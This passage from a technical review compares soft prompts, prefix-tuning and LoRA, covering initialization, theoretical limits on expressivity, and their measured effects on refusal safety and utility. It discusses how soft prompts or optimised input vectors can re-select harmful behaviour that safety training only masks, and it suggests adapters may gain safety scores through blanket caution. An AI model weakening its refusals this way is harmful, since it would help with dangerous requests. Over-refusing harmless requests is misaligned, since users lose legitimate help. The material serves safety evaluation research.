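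When prompts began with the answers, the vocabulary words closest to the trained vectors were usually still those answers, even after 30,000 updates at a high learning rate. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, also found that the starting distribution strongly affects where the trained vectors end up. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, report that trained soft prompts occupy parts of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language.

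#### A start that means nothing

The most relevant recent comparison is *Your Model Already Knows*, in which the researchers started soft prompts of one to three virtual tokens in five ways and trained each on nine of their image collections. They argue that a new component should change nothing at the start, so they prefer to start from the embedding of a single space character, which leaves the meaning of the request unchanged. The second column of scores is for the collection where the untrained model was already best, which contains images of plants and animals.

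| Starting vectors | Average mAP, nine collections | mAP, the model's best collection |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 | 27.6 |
| Space character | 12.4 | 28.8 |
| Random numbers | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| Description of the task | 9.6 | 30.3 |
| Names of the objects to find | 9.0 | 22.6 |
| Average of all token embeddings | 7.5 | 13.3 |

The collection on which the model already scored highest is the most relevant to disturbance, because the model had the most skill to lose there. Starting from a space preserved that skill, while a random start lowered its score by 8 points and an average embedding lowered it by more than 14. On a collection of wood defects, where the model initially scored only 5.9, a random start gave the best result, 13.1, compared with 11.0 for a space. A bad start seems to do the most harm where the model is already competent, as an instruction-tuned model is at refusing.

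The trained vectors also stayed near their starting points in this experiment. The vocabulary tokens nearest to them after training were close to those nearest to them before training.

The average of all token embeddings did worst, although it is neither unusually long nor far from the vocabulary. It corresponds to no actual token, so the model may never have learned to ignore it or make sense of it. Object names are real words, yet on average they barely improved on having no soft prompt. The results therefore don't simply favour ordinary embeddings over random ones. Like LoRA and IA³, the best start initially changes the model's behaviour very little. The change isn't zero, because even a space occupies a position and takes some attention.

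The scores come from single training runs, and different random seeds gave results 20% to 28% apart. That variation could reorder the middle of the table but probably doesn't explain the gap between 28.8 and 13.3. Starting from the average embedding also gave the lowest error on held-out examples in every collection, even though the model usually found fewer objects. A developer who chose a soft prompt by its training objective alone could therefore pick the one that damaged the model most.

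### Prefixes that begin by changing nothing

Prefix-tuning can start with the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Hugging Face lets developers initially set the added keys and values to zero, which weakens the prefix at first and, according to its documentation, makes training results less variable. The zeros still take a little attention away from the request. Hugging Face advises developers to start with the keys and values from a short neutral text such as "Question: ", then try a longer text about the task, and to use zeros if no suitable text is available.

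LLaMA-Adapter avoids even this small effect by computing attention to the text and attention to the added vectors in two separate softmaxes. It then multiplies the second result by a trained number $g$, called a gate. If $h$ is the head's original output and $\Delta h$ is the weighted average of the added values, the new output is

$$h'=h+g\,\Delta h$$

The gate $g$ starts at zero, so $h'=h$ and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. The first update changes only the gate, because the gradients for the added vectors contain $g$ as a factor. Once the gate is nonzero, the vectors begin to train too. In LoRA, $B$ plays the same role as the gate.

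In Qi and colleagues' comparison, LLaMA-Adapter preserved refusals about as badly as prefix-tuning, even though it starts training without changing the model's behaviour. This suggests that a no-change start does not protect a model by itself. However, the result came from one model and one dataset, at a much higher learning rate than Taraghi and colleagues used. Training at such a rate can probably undo a poor start, and it can also move a model far from a good one. The starting point is therefore a more likely cause of damage when training is weak.

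### An experiment that could separate the causes

As a first step, a team could attach 20 default random vectors, without training them, to each of the four models in Taraghi and colleagues' study, run the 330 harmful requests and the bias questions, and repeat this with perhaps 20 random draws. If the untrained prompts lowered safety by around 6 points on average, the random start alone could account for prompt tuning's loss. If they had almost no effect, training must have caused it. The same test with an untrained P-tuning network would show whether its smaller vectors do less harm.

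Taraghi and colleagues could use the models they have already trained to test whether the random start causes the damage. They trained soft prompts for one epoch and for five, at two learning rates that differed by a factor of 50, but they published the effects of these settings for all the methods combined. If the random start is the cause, nearly all the damage from prompt tuning should appear after one epoch at the lower rate. Damage that grew steadily with more training would suggest that the prompts had learned something harmful.

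The next step would be to train soft prompts from several starts:

- the default random vectors
- random vectors shortened to the length of real embeddings
- the embeddings of common tokens
- the embeddings of a short neutral text
- a gated prefix that starts at zero.

Each starting point would need its own tuned learning rate, because a shared rate would favour whichever one it suited. Researchers would also have to compare prompts that had learned the task about equally well and record how far the vectors had moved. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of an attention sink, they would run each version twice, once with the virtual tokens before the opening marker and once with them after it.

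The team could also run the reverse test on LoRA by filling $B$ with random numbers instead of zeros, making them large enough to disturb the model's initial responses as much as a random soft prompt does. If LoRA then lost as much safety as prompt tuning at the same low learning rate, LoRA's usual advantage would come largely from its starting point. If LoRA recovered while the soft prompt did not, the difference would depend more on what each method can change.

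## How far a soft prompt can move a frozen model

LoRA can change how a model computes attention, whereas a soft prompt can only add to what the model attends to. Several teams have proved that this limits what a soft prompt can teach. That limit doesn't show that soft prompts disturb a model less than adapters do, because a soft prompt that can't teach a new skill may still switch a model from one existing behaviour to another. For example, an instruction-tuned model can already both refuse requests and answer them, so a soft prompt may be able to make it answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

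### What a prefix can't change within a layer

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analysed prefix-tuning because it is the most flexible kind of soft prompt. Any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompt tuning and P-tuning.

Their argument starts with the attention weights in a single layer. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* of the text when there is no prefix. A prefix that takes a share $\lambda_i$ of the attention multiplies all of these weights by $1-\lambda_i$, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

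$$\frac{(1-\lambda_i)\,\alpha_{ij}}{(1-\lambda_i)\,\alpha_{ik}}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}}$$

To adapt an example from the paper, suppose "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 30% to "soup". If a prefix takes half of all the attention, those shares fall to 30% and 15%, and "salad" still gets twice as much as "soup". No prefix can make "tomato" attend more to "soup" than to "salad" in that layer.

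The prefix changes the layer's output by scaling it down and adding a vector. With one virtual token, the added vector always points in the same direction, and the input affects only its length. With *k* virtual tokens, the vector can vary within a space of up to *k* dimensions. But Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes, attention was split among the virtual tokens in nearly the same way for every input, so the vector's direction barely changed.

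LoRA can change the match scores themselves. Let $H=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ combine the query and key matrices, so that the score between positions *i* and *j* is $x_i^{\top}Hx_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. If LoRA changes $H$ to $H+\Delta H$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\alpha'_{ij}}{\alpha'_{ik}}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top}\,\Delta H\,(x_j-x_k)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

With a suitable $\Delta H$, "tomato" can attend more to "soup" than to "salad". IA³ can also change the ratio of these two attention weights by rescaling the keys, but within narrower limits.

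### What a prefix can change in later layers

The limit holds strictly only in the first layer, because later layers receive inputs that the prefix has already changed. Petrov and colleagues worked through a simplified case with two attention layers and nothing between them. Let $t_i$ be the first layer's original output at position *i*, and let $\mu$ be the value vector of a single virtual token. With the prefix in place, the second layer's match score, before scaling, is

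$$(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j+\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu$$

Without the prefix, the score would be $t_i^{\top}Ht_j$. The part containing $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ depends on the content at position *j*, so the prefix can raise or lower the attention that particular words receive. In the second layer, the prefix can stop "salad" from receiving more attention than "soup", which it couldn't do in the first.

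A prefix still can't add a new rule for matching one word with another. Apart from the attention shares, each part it adds depends on the content of at most one of the two positions, while LoRA's $\Delta H$ acts on both together. But a chat model has dozens of layers, and a prefix can shift attention in every layer after the first. The fixed pattern within a single layer therefore does little to protect a refusal that depends on the whole network.

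### Sorting numbers

Petrov and colleagues tested their argument on very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to retrain it to sort them in descending order. The prefix had one virtual token, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Correct ascending order | Correct descending order |
|---|---|---|
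| Original training only | 91% | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning on descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Prefix-tuning on descending order | 0% | 0% |

The original model attended to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but the prefix could not. The researchers present the result as a failure to learn, but it also shows a large disturbance, because the model with the prefix attached completely lost its old skill without gaining the new one.

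Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. The researchers trained another small model on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to 1% or less. The model's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each prefix, so the researchers called the added vector a "task selector".

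A prefix could also combine skills. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten virtual tokens reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, which the model had never done. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it appears. A rank-1 LoRA reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored zero.

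The LoRA in that test changed only the feed-forward networks, not the query and key matrices, though it could still affect what later layers attended to by changing their inputs. LoRA's advantage therefore doesn't come only from changing the attention calculation directly. It can also apply a trained transformation to the content at each position, whereas a prefix can only add vectors and leave the frozen network to process the result.

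Petrov and colleagues confirmed on the first layer of LLaMA, a full-size language model, that a prefix leaves the relative attention unchanged. But their learning experiments all used toy problems, and they left open how far the limits apply to large models. A large model has learned so many skills that a seemingly new task may be a combination of them.

### Two examples that one layer can't learn

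Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that some one-layer transformers cannot learn a certain dataset of just two examples with a soft prompt of any length. Each example has two tokens. The first tokens differ and the last are the same, but the model has to produce a different output at the last token of each example.

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the attention outputs at the last token in the two examples, before any soft prompt. The soft prompt contributes $p$, the weighted average of its values. Because the last token and the virtual tokens are the same in both examples, $p$ is the same too. The new outputs are

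$$h_1=(1-\lambda_1)\,a_1+\lambda_1\,p,\qquad h_2=(1-\lambda_2)\,a_2+\lambda_2\,p$$

Suppose that $a_1=(0,0)$ has to become $(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0,1)$ has to become $(1,1)$. The second coordinate must stay at 0 in the first example and at 1 in the second, so the second coordinate of $p$ would have to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible. More virtual tokens give more control over $p$, but the two examples still have to share it. The full proof also shows that the frozen feed-forward network can't remove this limit, under assumptions about its weights that the researchers consider mild.

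LoRA on the feed-forward network can solve the problem, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ already differ and the network only has to learn a different output for each. Wang and colleagues built three such datasets and trained on them. With soft prompts, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while a rank-2 LoRA brought the error below $10^{-10}$.

#### Why another theorem seems to say the opposite

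The same paper proves that prompt tuning is universal, meaning that it can approximate any function whose output doesn't change too sharply with its input. This result is compatible with the two-example theorem because it relies on a specially built transformer, which can approximate any such function given the right soft prompt. The two-example theorem shows that a fairly ordinary layer can't perform some tasks with any soft prompt.

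In this construction, the soft prompt only selects a function that the frozen weights can already compute. Wang and colleagues round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. With one number in and one number out, each rounded to one of ten values, there are $10^{10}$ possible functions. They then design a transformer that can compute every one of these functions and use the soft prompt as an index to select one.

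Later papers made such constructions smaller. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a single attention head is enough if the network's depth grows in proportion to input length. But the designs remain far from real models. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues calculated that one published construction would need a prompt with more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs.

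Meyer and colleagues also proved limits that apply to every transformer, including those that read from left to right. The number of input-output pairs a model can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and for any given model, extra length eventually stops helping. These limits restrict how much new information a soft prompt can supply. They don't rule out a soft prompt that makes a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse, because the model's weights may already contain the answer.

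The two-example theorem has not been proved for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues give a limit for several layers, but it restricts the size of the soft prompt and requires that any change in a layer's input produce a smaller change in its output.

### A prompt as evidence about a coin

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, by Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, explains selection in terms of probability. A model trained on text from many sources learns to infer what kind of source the text so far comes from and to predict accordingly, and a prompt supplies extra evidence for that inference. The prompt can fully adapt an ideal predictor to a new task if the task is one of the pretraining sources, but may fail if the task mixes several sources or requires substantially new behaviour.

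The researchers tested this with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100%. After *n* flips with *h* heads, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

They then adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A written prompt here is a list of made-up flips. Six flips with one head give an estimated chance of heads of 2/8, or 25%, and six flips with no heads give 1/8, or 12.5%. None of the 64 possible lists of six flips produced the best possible predictions, but a soft prompt of six vectors did, because its vectors don't have to represent heads or tails and can put the network in a state that no list of six flips can.

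The harder task used two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with an equal chance of either at the start of each sequence. Suppose the first ten flips include six heads. Someone who knows these are the only two coins should be 94% sure they have the 80% coin, and should give the next flip a 76% chance of heads. The original network would predict about 7/12, or 58%. Made-up flips can move its predictions closer to those for a coin with one known bias, but they can't make it predict as if the coin must have one of exactly two biases.

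Soft prompts improved predictions on the two-coin task but did not reach the best possible level, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached that level. The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real coin flips, so this experiment is better evidence than the theory that soft prompts face a similar limit.

### Soft prompts on untrained networks

Soft prompts can do more than select skills from earlier training, since they can also work on an untrained network. Genewein and colleagues found that a soft prompt brought an untrained transformer close to the best possible predictions, both for random coins and for the two-coin task. Performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompt, and the method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

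A 2026 proof helps to explain this. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that a one-layer attention network with random weights can almost always approximate any sufficiently smooth function, given the right soft prompt. Each virtual token stores one example, consisting of an input $x_i$ and its answer $y_i$. The researchers choose its vector so that it receives more attention the closer the new input $x$ is to $x_i$. The network's output is then approximately

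$$\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2b^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2b^2}}$$

where *b* sets how close an example must be to count. This is an average of the stored answers, weighted towards the most similar examples. The random weights contain no knowledge of the function, so in this case the soft prompt really does teach.

This result is consistent with the two-example theorem. Hsu and Lai consider one-token inputs, so two different inputs have different queries and can draw different averages from the virtual tokens. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the last tokens are identical, so they get the same average. Because language depends heavily on how words combine, the two-example case is closer to what a chat model handles.

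Teaching in this way also takes many virtual tokens. For functions with a limited slope, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where *n* is the number of virtual tokens and *d* the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the error takes 4 times as many virtual tokens when *d* is 2, and 64 times as many when *d* is 10. Hsu and Lai calculate their vectors by solving equations, so their proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

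An earlier experiment suggests that little of this carries over to language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefix-tuning worked well on a pretrained GPT-2 model, but on one with random weights it did barely better than always giving the most common label. The claim that soft prompts can only select is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it fairly describes what short soft prompts mostly do in language models.

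### Selecting a behaviour that safety training suppressed

Petrov and colleagues suggest that a prefix's limited power could be an advantage, because a prefix won't destroy the skills a model learned in pretraining or steer it towards new harmful behaviour. But they also point out that people have found written prompts that make safety-trained models misbehave, and conclude that current safety training masks undesirable skills rather than removing them. If so, a soft prompt could still select undesirable skills the model already has.

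Optimised input vectors can elicit responses that a model normally refuses to give. Developers who tune a model on ordinary conversations aren't trying to do this, but their examples nearly always show the model answering. A soft prompt trained on these examples could make the model more likely to answer in general, including when a request is harmful.

This would explain how soft prompts could learn poorly in PEFT-Bench yet still reduce safety in Taraghi and colleagues' comparison. The sorting experiment and the robot that got worse at opening a drawer show the same combination on a smaller scale. But Taraghi and colleagues did not test whether their soft prompts worked by selecting compliance, and damage from the random starting vectors would also produce poor learning and lower safety.

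The argument also doesn't show that soft prompts are more dangerous than LoRA, which can select existing behaviours as well as teach new ones. LoRA is more powerful, so it can do damage in more ways, but it may also allow more targeted corrections, which could explain its success in the robot experiment.

Testing a model with many written prompts doesn't show everything a soft prompt could make it do. Petrov and colleagues started LLaMA-7B from each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single virtual token, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and there were still more to find. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, for some sets of questions, written prompts of practical length can't fit every possible set of answers. They say soft prompts don't have this limit.

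### Translating a soft prompt into words

Khashabi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the words closest to a soft prompt's vectors can be badly misleading about what the prompt does. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) summarises that work as showing that these words are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task the soft prompt performs. Looking them up, as Lester and colleagues did, is the simplest way to read a soft prompt, but it may not reveal an unwanted change to a developer.

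Kongsomjit and colleagues tried to do better by training a model to translate soft prompts into text. They first trained soft prompts of 20 virtual tokens for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one for each of hundreds of language tasks that had written instructions. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the same model to write out a task's instructions from its soft prompt. To test a translation, they gave it to the original model as an ordinary prompt and measured how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

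The table compares the translator with InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts a soft prompt's internal activations into a request for a description. The generic prompt was only a request for the model's best prediction.

| Measure | Translator | InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|
| Translations that did at least as well as the generic prompt | 84% | 47% |
| Average score, as a share of the soft prompt's score | 32% | 13% |

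Only 25% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the true instructions. The researchers generated ten translations of each soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on training examples, so a single translation would probably be less reliable.

The translator only partly explains the low share of 32%. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the translations scored 0.22, but even the true instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A correct description of a task therefore leaves out most of what makes the soft prompt work, perhaps including the exact form of the answers.

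Some translations were entirely wrong. One soft prompt was for rating sentences from "terrible" to "great", but the translator described it as sorting them into invitations, calls for retweets and other information. The description was fluent and specific, and a reader who didn't know the task would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Even a much more accurate translator of this kind could miss a loss of safety. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained theirs only on task descriptions, and they note that it can't explain how a soft prompt performs its task. If a soft prompt for summarising reports also weakened refusals, the translation would probably cover only the summarising. LoRA's matrices are no easier to read, so with either method a developer has to attach the trained component and test the model on harmful requests.

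## Effects on instruction following, and what they mean for the safety scores

A tuned model's safety score can fall because the model has started to help with harmful requests, or because all its answers have become incoherent and an automated judge misclassifies them as unsafe. Incoherence can also raise the score, since a meaningless reply to a request for malware is harmless. To interpret the safety scores of the models with soft prompts, we need to know how well they still answered ordinary requests.

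### The utility test

Taraghi and colleagues measured instruction following by having GPT-4o grade responses from 1 to 10, using the grading instructions from MT-Bench, a common test of chat models. They call this measure utility. Each model answered 100 single-turn prompts from the unused part of the dataset it was trained on.

The researchers reported each method's results as effect sizes instead of average grades. Under the guidelines they followed, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

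| Comparison | Significant difference in utility | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA and the original models | No | – |
| IA³ and the original models | Yes | 0.45 |
| Prompt tuning and the original models | Yes | 0.75 |
| P-tuning and the original models | Yes | 0.80 |
| IA³ and prompt tuning | IA³ better | 0.88 |
| IA³ and P-tuning | IA³ better | 0.94 |
| LoRA and P-tuning | LoRA better | 0.80 |
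| LoRA and prompt tuning | No | – |
| LoRA and IA³ | No | – |
| Prompt tuning and P-tuning | No | – |

The published effect sizes don't show whether utility rose or fell from its original level. P-tuning almost certainly lowered it, because P-tuning did worse than LoRA, and LoRA did not differ significantly from the original models. Prompt tuning probably lowered utility too, since it produced most of the worst losses. IA³ could have raised or lowered it, but its significant result is further evidence that it changed the models.

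The six comparisons between methods came out the same way as they did for safety. Soft prompts therefore seem to have damaged the models' answers in general, not only their refusals.

SFT significantly changed utility, while DPO did not. Dataset, learning rate and number of epochs made no significant difference. Among the original models, Mistral changed most, followed by Gemma and Qwen. Llama did not change significantly, partly because the researchers had already removed its worst results.

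### The models that broke down

Of the 264 models, 10 failed to run because their output probabilities contained invalid values. Taraghi and colleagues removed another 19 because they lost an extreme amount of utility, up to 85%. With an 85% loss, a model that started with a grade of 8 would score 1.2, almost the lowest grade possible.

Extreme losses were identified with a standard rule called Tukey's fences, which removes any result that falls outside the middle half of the results by more than one and a half times the range that half covers. If the middle half of the models changed by between −10% and 0%, for example, the rule would remove any model that lost more than 25%.

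Thirteen of the 19 removed models were Llama models with prompt tuning. The team had trained 18 such models, three in each of six settings, and two more of them failed to run, which leaves at most three. Across all other combinations of model and method, the team lost 14 of 246 models, or about 6%.

Llama's apparent stability under prompt tuning is therefore based on very few runs, and the researchers kept those runs because they had stayed coherent. The same weakness affects Llama's bias results under prompt tuning and the comparison between LoRA and prompt tuning, which found no significant difference in safety. That comparison needs a result from both methods in the same setting, so Llama could supply at most three of its six pairs, and the comparison is based mostly on the other three models.

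Leaving out broken models makes sense if the aim is to advise developers, who would not release a model that can't hold a conversation. It is less suitable for comparing how much each method disturbs a model, because it removes the largest disturbances.

### How much the filtering hides

The two published safety figures for prompt tuning don't match, and the filtering may explain why. Both cover models trained with SFT on UltraFeedback, but the average changes in safety exclude the models that were filtered out, while the check with a second judge covered all 12 models for each method. The table compares each method's unsafe rate across all runs with its filtered rate, which is the original models' average of 18.7% plus the filtered change. Both rates use Llama Guard 2's labels.

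| Method | Unsafe rate implied by the filtered average | Unsafe rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| IA³ | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Prompt tuning | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| P-tuning | 34.0% | 34.1% |

The two rates agree closely for every method except prompt tuning, so filtering is the likely reason for its 3.8-point gap. With all runs included, prompt tuning lowered safety by about 10 points instead of 6.3.

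A gap of 3.8 points in an average over four models amounts to about 15 points for a single model. If the removed runs were all Llama's, and at least one other Llama run remained in the filtered average, then restoring the removed runs would raise Llama's unsafe rate by about 15 points. If no Llama run remained, the filtered average covers only Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, and Llama's unsafe rate over all its runs works out as

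$$4\times28.8-\big(44.8+7.9+16.1+3\times6.3\big)\approx28\%$$

The first three numbers in brackets are the unsafe rates of the other original models. Llama's rate before training was 6%. Llama was not stable under prompt tuning in this setting.

Filtering also changes the evidence about longer soft prompts. Without filtering, safety falls by about 10 points with 20 virtual tokens, more than the apparently unfiltered 8.2 points with 50, so safety no longer worsens steadily with length. Prompts of 100 virtual tokens still reduced safety the most, but the trend is weaker evidence that random starting vectors cause the harm.

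### Harmful help or nonsense

For prompt tuning, Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4.1 labelled almost the same share of responses unsafe. GPT-4.1 was instructed to use that label only for responses that gave real help, so it should have labelled far fewer of the soft-prompt responses unsafe if Llama Guard 2 had been mistaking nonsense for unsafe content.

We can apply a stricter standard by counting only the responses that both judges labelled unsafe. If the judges label *a* and *b* percent of the responses unsafe and disagree about *d* percent, then both label

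$$\frac{a+b-d}{2}$$

percent unsafe. For prompt tuning, this is (28.8 + 28.5 − 14.0) / 2, or about 21.7%.

| Method | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe according to both judges |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| IA³ | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Prompt tuning | 28.8% | 21.7% |
| P-tuning | 34.1% | 27.6% |

By this standard, models with prompt tuning still gave about twice as many unsafe responses as models with LoRA, and models with P-tuning gave more than two and a half times as many. So most of the gap between soft prompts and adapters probably comes from responses that give harmful help. However, the judges disagreed most often about prompt tuning, as one would expect if its responses were harder to understand.

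GPT-4.1 may also misjudge broken text no matter how it is instructed. Having people rate a few hundred of the responses would be a better check, but Taraghi and colleagues have not published such ratings.

### How safety and utility moved together

The researchers also found that, with soft prompts, the models that lost the most safety tended to lose the most utility, and this correlation was significant. With adapters the correlation was negative, so the models that gained the most safety tended to become less useful.

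Soft prompts lowered safety on average and probably lowered utility too, so the positive correlation mostly means that the two fell together. Taraghi and colleagues describe soft prompts as "better at aligning utility and safety", which makes the correlation sound like an advantage. Safety and utility may both have fallen because a soft prompt disrupts much of what the model learned in instruction tuning, including how to answer well and when to refuse. This would fit the second judge's results, because a model can write worse answers in general and still give usable help with a harmful request.

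The negative correlation for adapters makes their safety gains less impressive. A model can become safer by recognising harmful requests better, or by giving shorter, vaguer or more cautious answers to everything. Mistral gained the most safety with adapters, and its utility changed more than that of any other model when all four methods were combined. Researchers could test whether caution explains the gain by giving the tuned models harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counting the refusals.

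These correlations combine results from different models. Safety and utility were strongly correlated in Mistral but only weakly, and not significantly, in Llama, so Mistral may account for much of the overall pattern.

### Why the answer format affects the bias test

Poor instruction following can also lower accuracy on the bias test, which required models to reply with only one option. For example, a tuned model might answer the question about the mathematics lesson with "It could be the boy or the girl, so there's no way to know." A person would count this as "unknown", but a program that searches the reply for one of the options might find "the boy" first and record it as an unjustified guess.

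*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in models given much heavier further training on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then add code, sometimes with the answer embedded in it, which made the answer hard to extract. The paper also summarises an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, in which most of the apparent loss of ability after fine-tuning came from weaker instruction following.

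In Taraghi and colleagues' results, bias-test accuracy and utility rose and fell together for all four methods, although the correlation was not significant for IA³. We would expect this if some of the lost accuracy came from poor instruction following.

The accuracy scores alone can't show how much of the decline comes from unusable replies rather than wrong choices. With prompts of 100 virtual tokens, average accuracy on questions that lacked the deciding information fell from about 62% to 29%, which is worse than picking one of the three options at random. But Gemma scored only 28% on these questions before any tuning, because it usually named somebody when it should have answered "unknown". When the question included the deciding information, the models with 100 virtual tokens still got about 61% right, so not all of them had stopped giving usable answers. Reporting how many replies contained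 anything besides a single option would largely separate the two causes.

### Direct tests of instruction following

IFEval is a stricter test than a grade for general helpfulness because a program can check its requirements, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. It contains 541 prompts with 834 such requirements, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). The strictest score counts a prompt as correct only if the answer meets every requirement. In that paper, a Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on instruction data met 77.6% of the individual requirements but met all the requirements in only 70.2% of the prompts.

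Helpfulness and strict instruction following don't always improve together. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that LoRA training on instruction data greatly improved numerical reasoning but didn't improve scores on IFEval or IFBench, two strict tests of instruction following. If even training on instructions can fail to improve this skill, a good grade from GPT-4o is not enough to show that a tuned model still follows instructions precisely.

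These IFEval results don't include soft prompts. There seem to be no published IFEval scores for an instruction-tuned model with prompt tuning or P-tuning, though some could be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. A likely reason, which Belanec and colleagues point to, is that researchers often test parameter-efficient methods mainly on language-understanding tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Without such scores, the utility test is the closest available comparison of instruction following after soft prompts and after adapters.

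#### What researchers know about LoRA and forgetting

There is more evidence about whether LoRA preserves general knowledge. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) still describes this as the usual pattern, but adds that developers can't predict the amount of forgetting from the training method alone and have to measure it.

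Later results mostly show small losses with LoRA. *Aletheia* (2026) reports how standard LoRA training changed ten models' scores on MMLU, a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, to a gain of 2.5. Mistral 7B lost 0.5 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 1.3.

But some of these figures are weak evidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 22.7% both before and after training, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A model of that size should do far better, so the test probably failed to parse its answers correctly. If so, the unchanged score doesn't show that the model retained what it knew.

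*LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training Qwen3 8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic mathematics. The researchers used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval, programming | 63.4% | 62.8% |

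The paper concludes that QLoRA "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting". The losses in mathematics and programming are tiny, at three problems out of 200 and one out of 164. The MMLU loss is harder to dismiss, at about 240 of the 9,183 questions used.

An average can also hide larger changes. A model that loses 2.6 points may have forgotten 2.6% of the answers, or it may have forgotten 12.6% and learned another 10%. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training. They also estimate how many answers would change from right to wrong by luck. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and each question has *k* options, the expected share is

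$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where *a* is the model's accuracy. With the MMLU scores above and four options, this gives (0.235 / 3) × 0.261, or about 2%. Researchers could make the same question-by-question comparison for refusals. A stable safety score can hide the fact that a model now refuses some requests it used to answer and answers others it used to refuse.

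This research on LoRA doesn't show that soft prompts forget more, because Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. LoRA can also forget much more at high ranks, as *Your Model Already Knows* showed with picture questions. *PEFT-Arena*, a more recent benchmark, measures how well parameter-efficient methods learn a task and how much general ability the model keeps. Every method it tested traded some of one for the other, in different patterns.

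Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* also measures forgetting by testing how well the tuned model predicts a sample of Wikipedia text. This test can detect damage to a model's basic knowledge of language, but a model can still predict Wikipedia text accurately after it has stopped refusing harmful requests or keeping to a word limit.

### Comparing safety at a known level of skill

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety tests of tuned models mean little unless researchers also check what the models have learned. They recommend training on a task whose answers a program can check, choosing the settings that give the best accuracy, and only then measuring safety. This avoids comparing a method that has learned its task with one that has failed or broken down.

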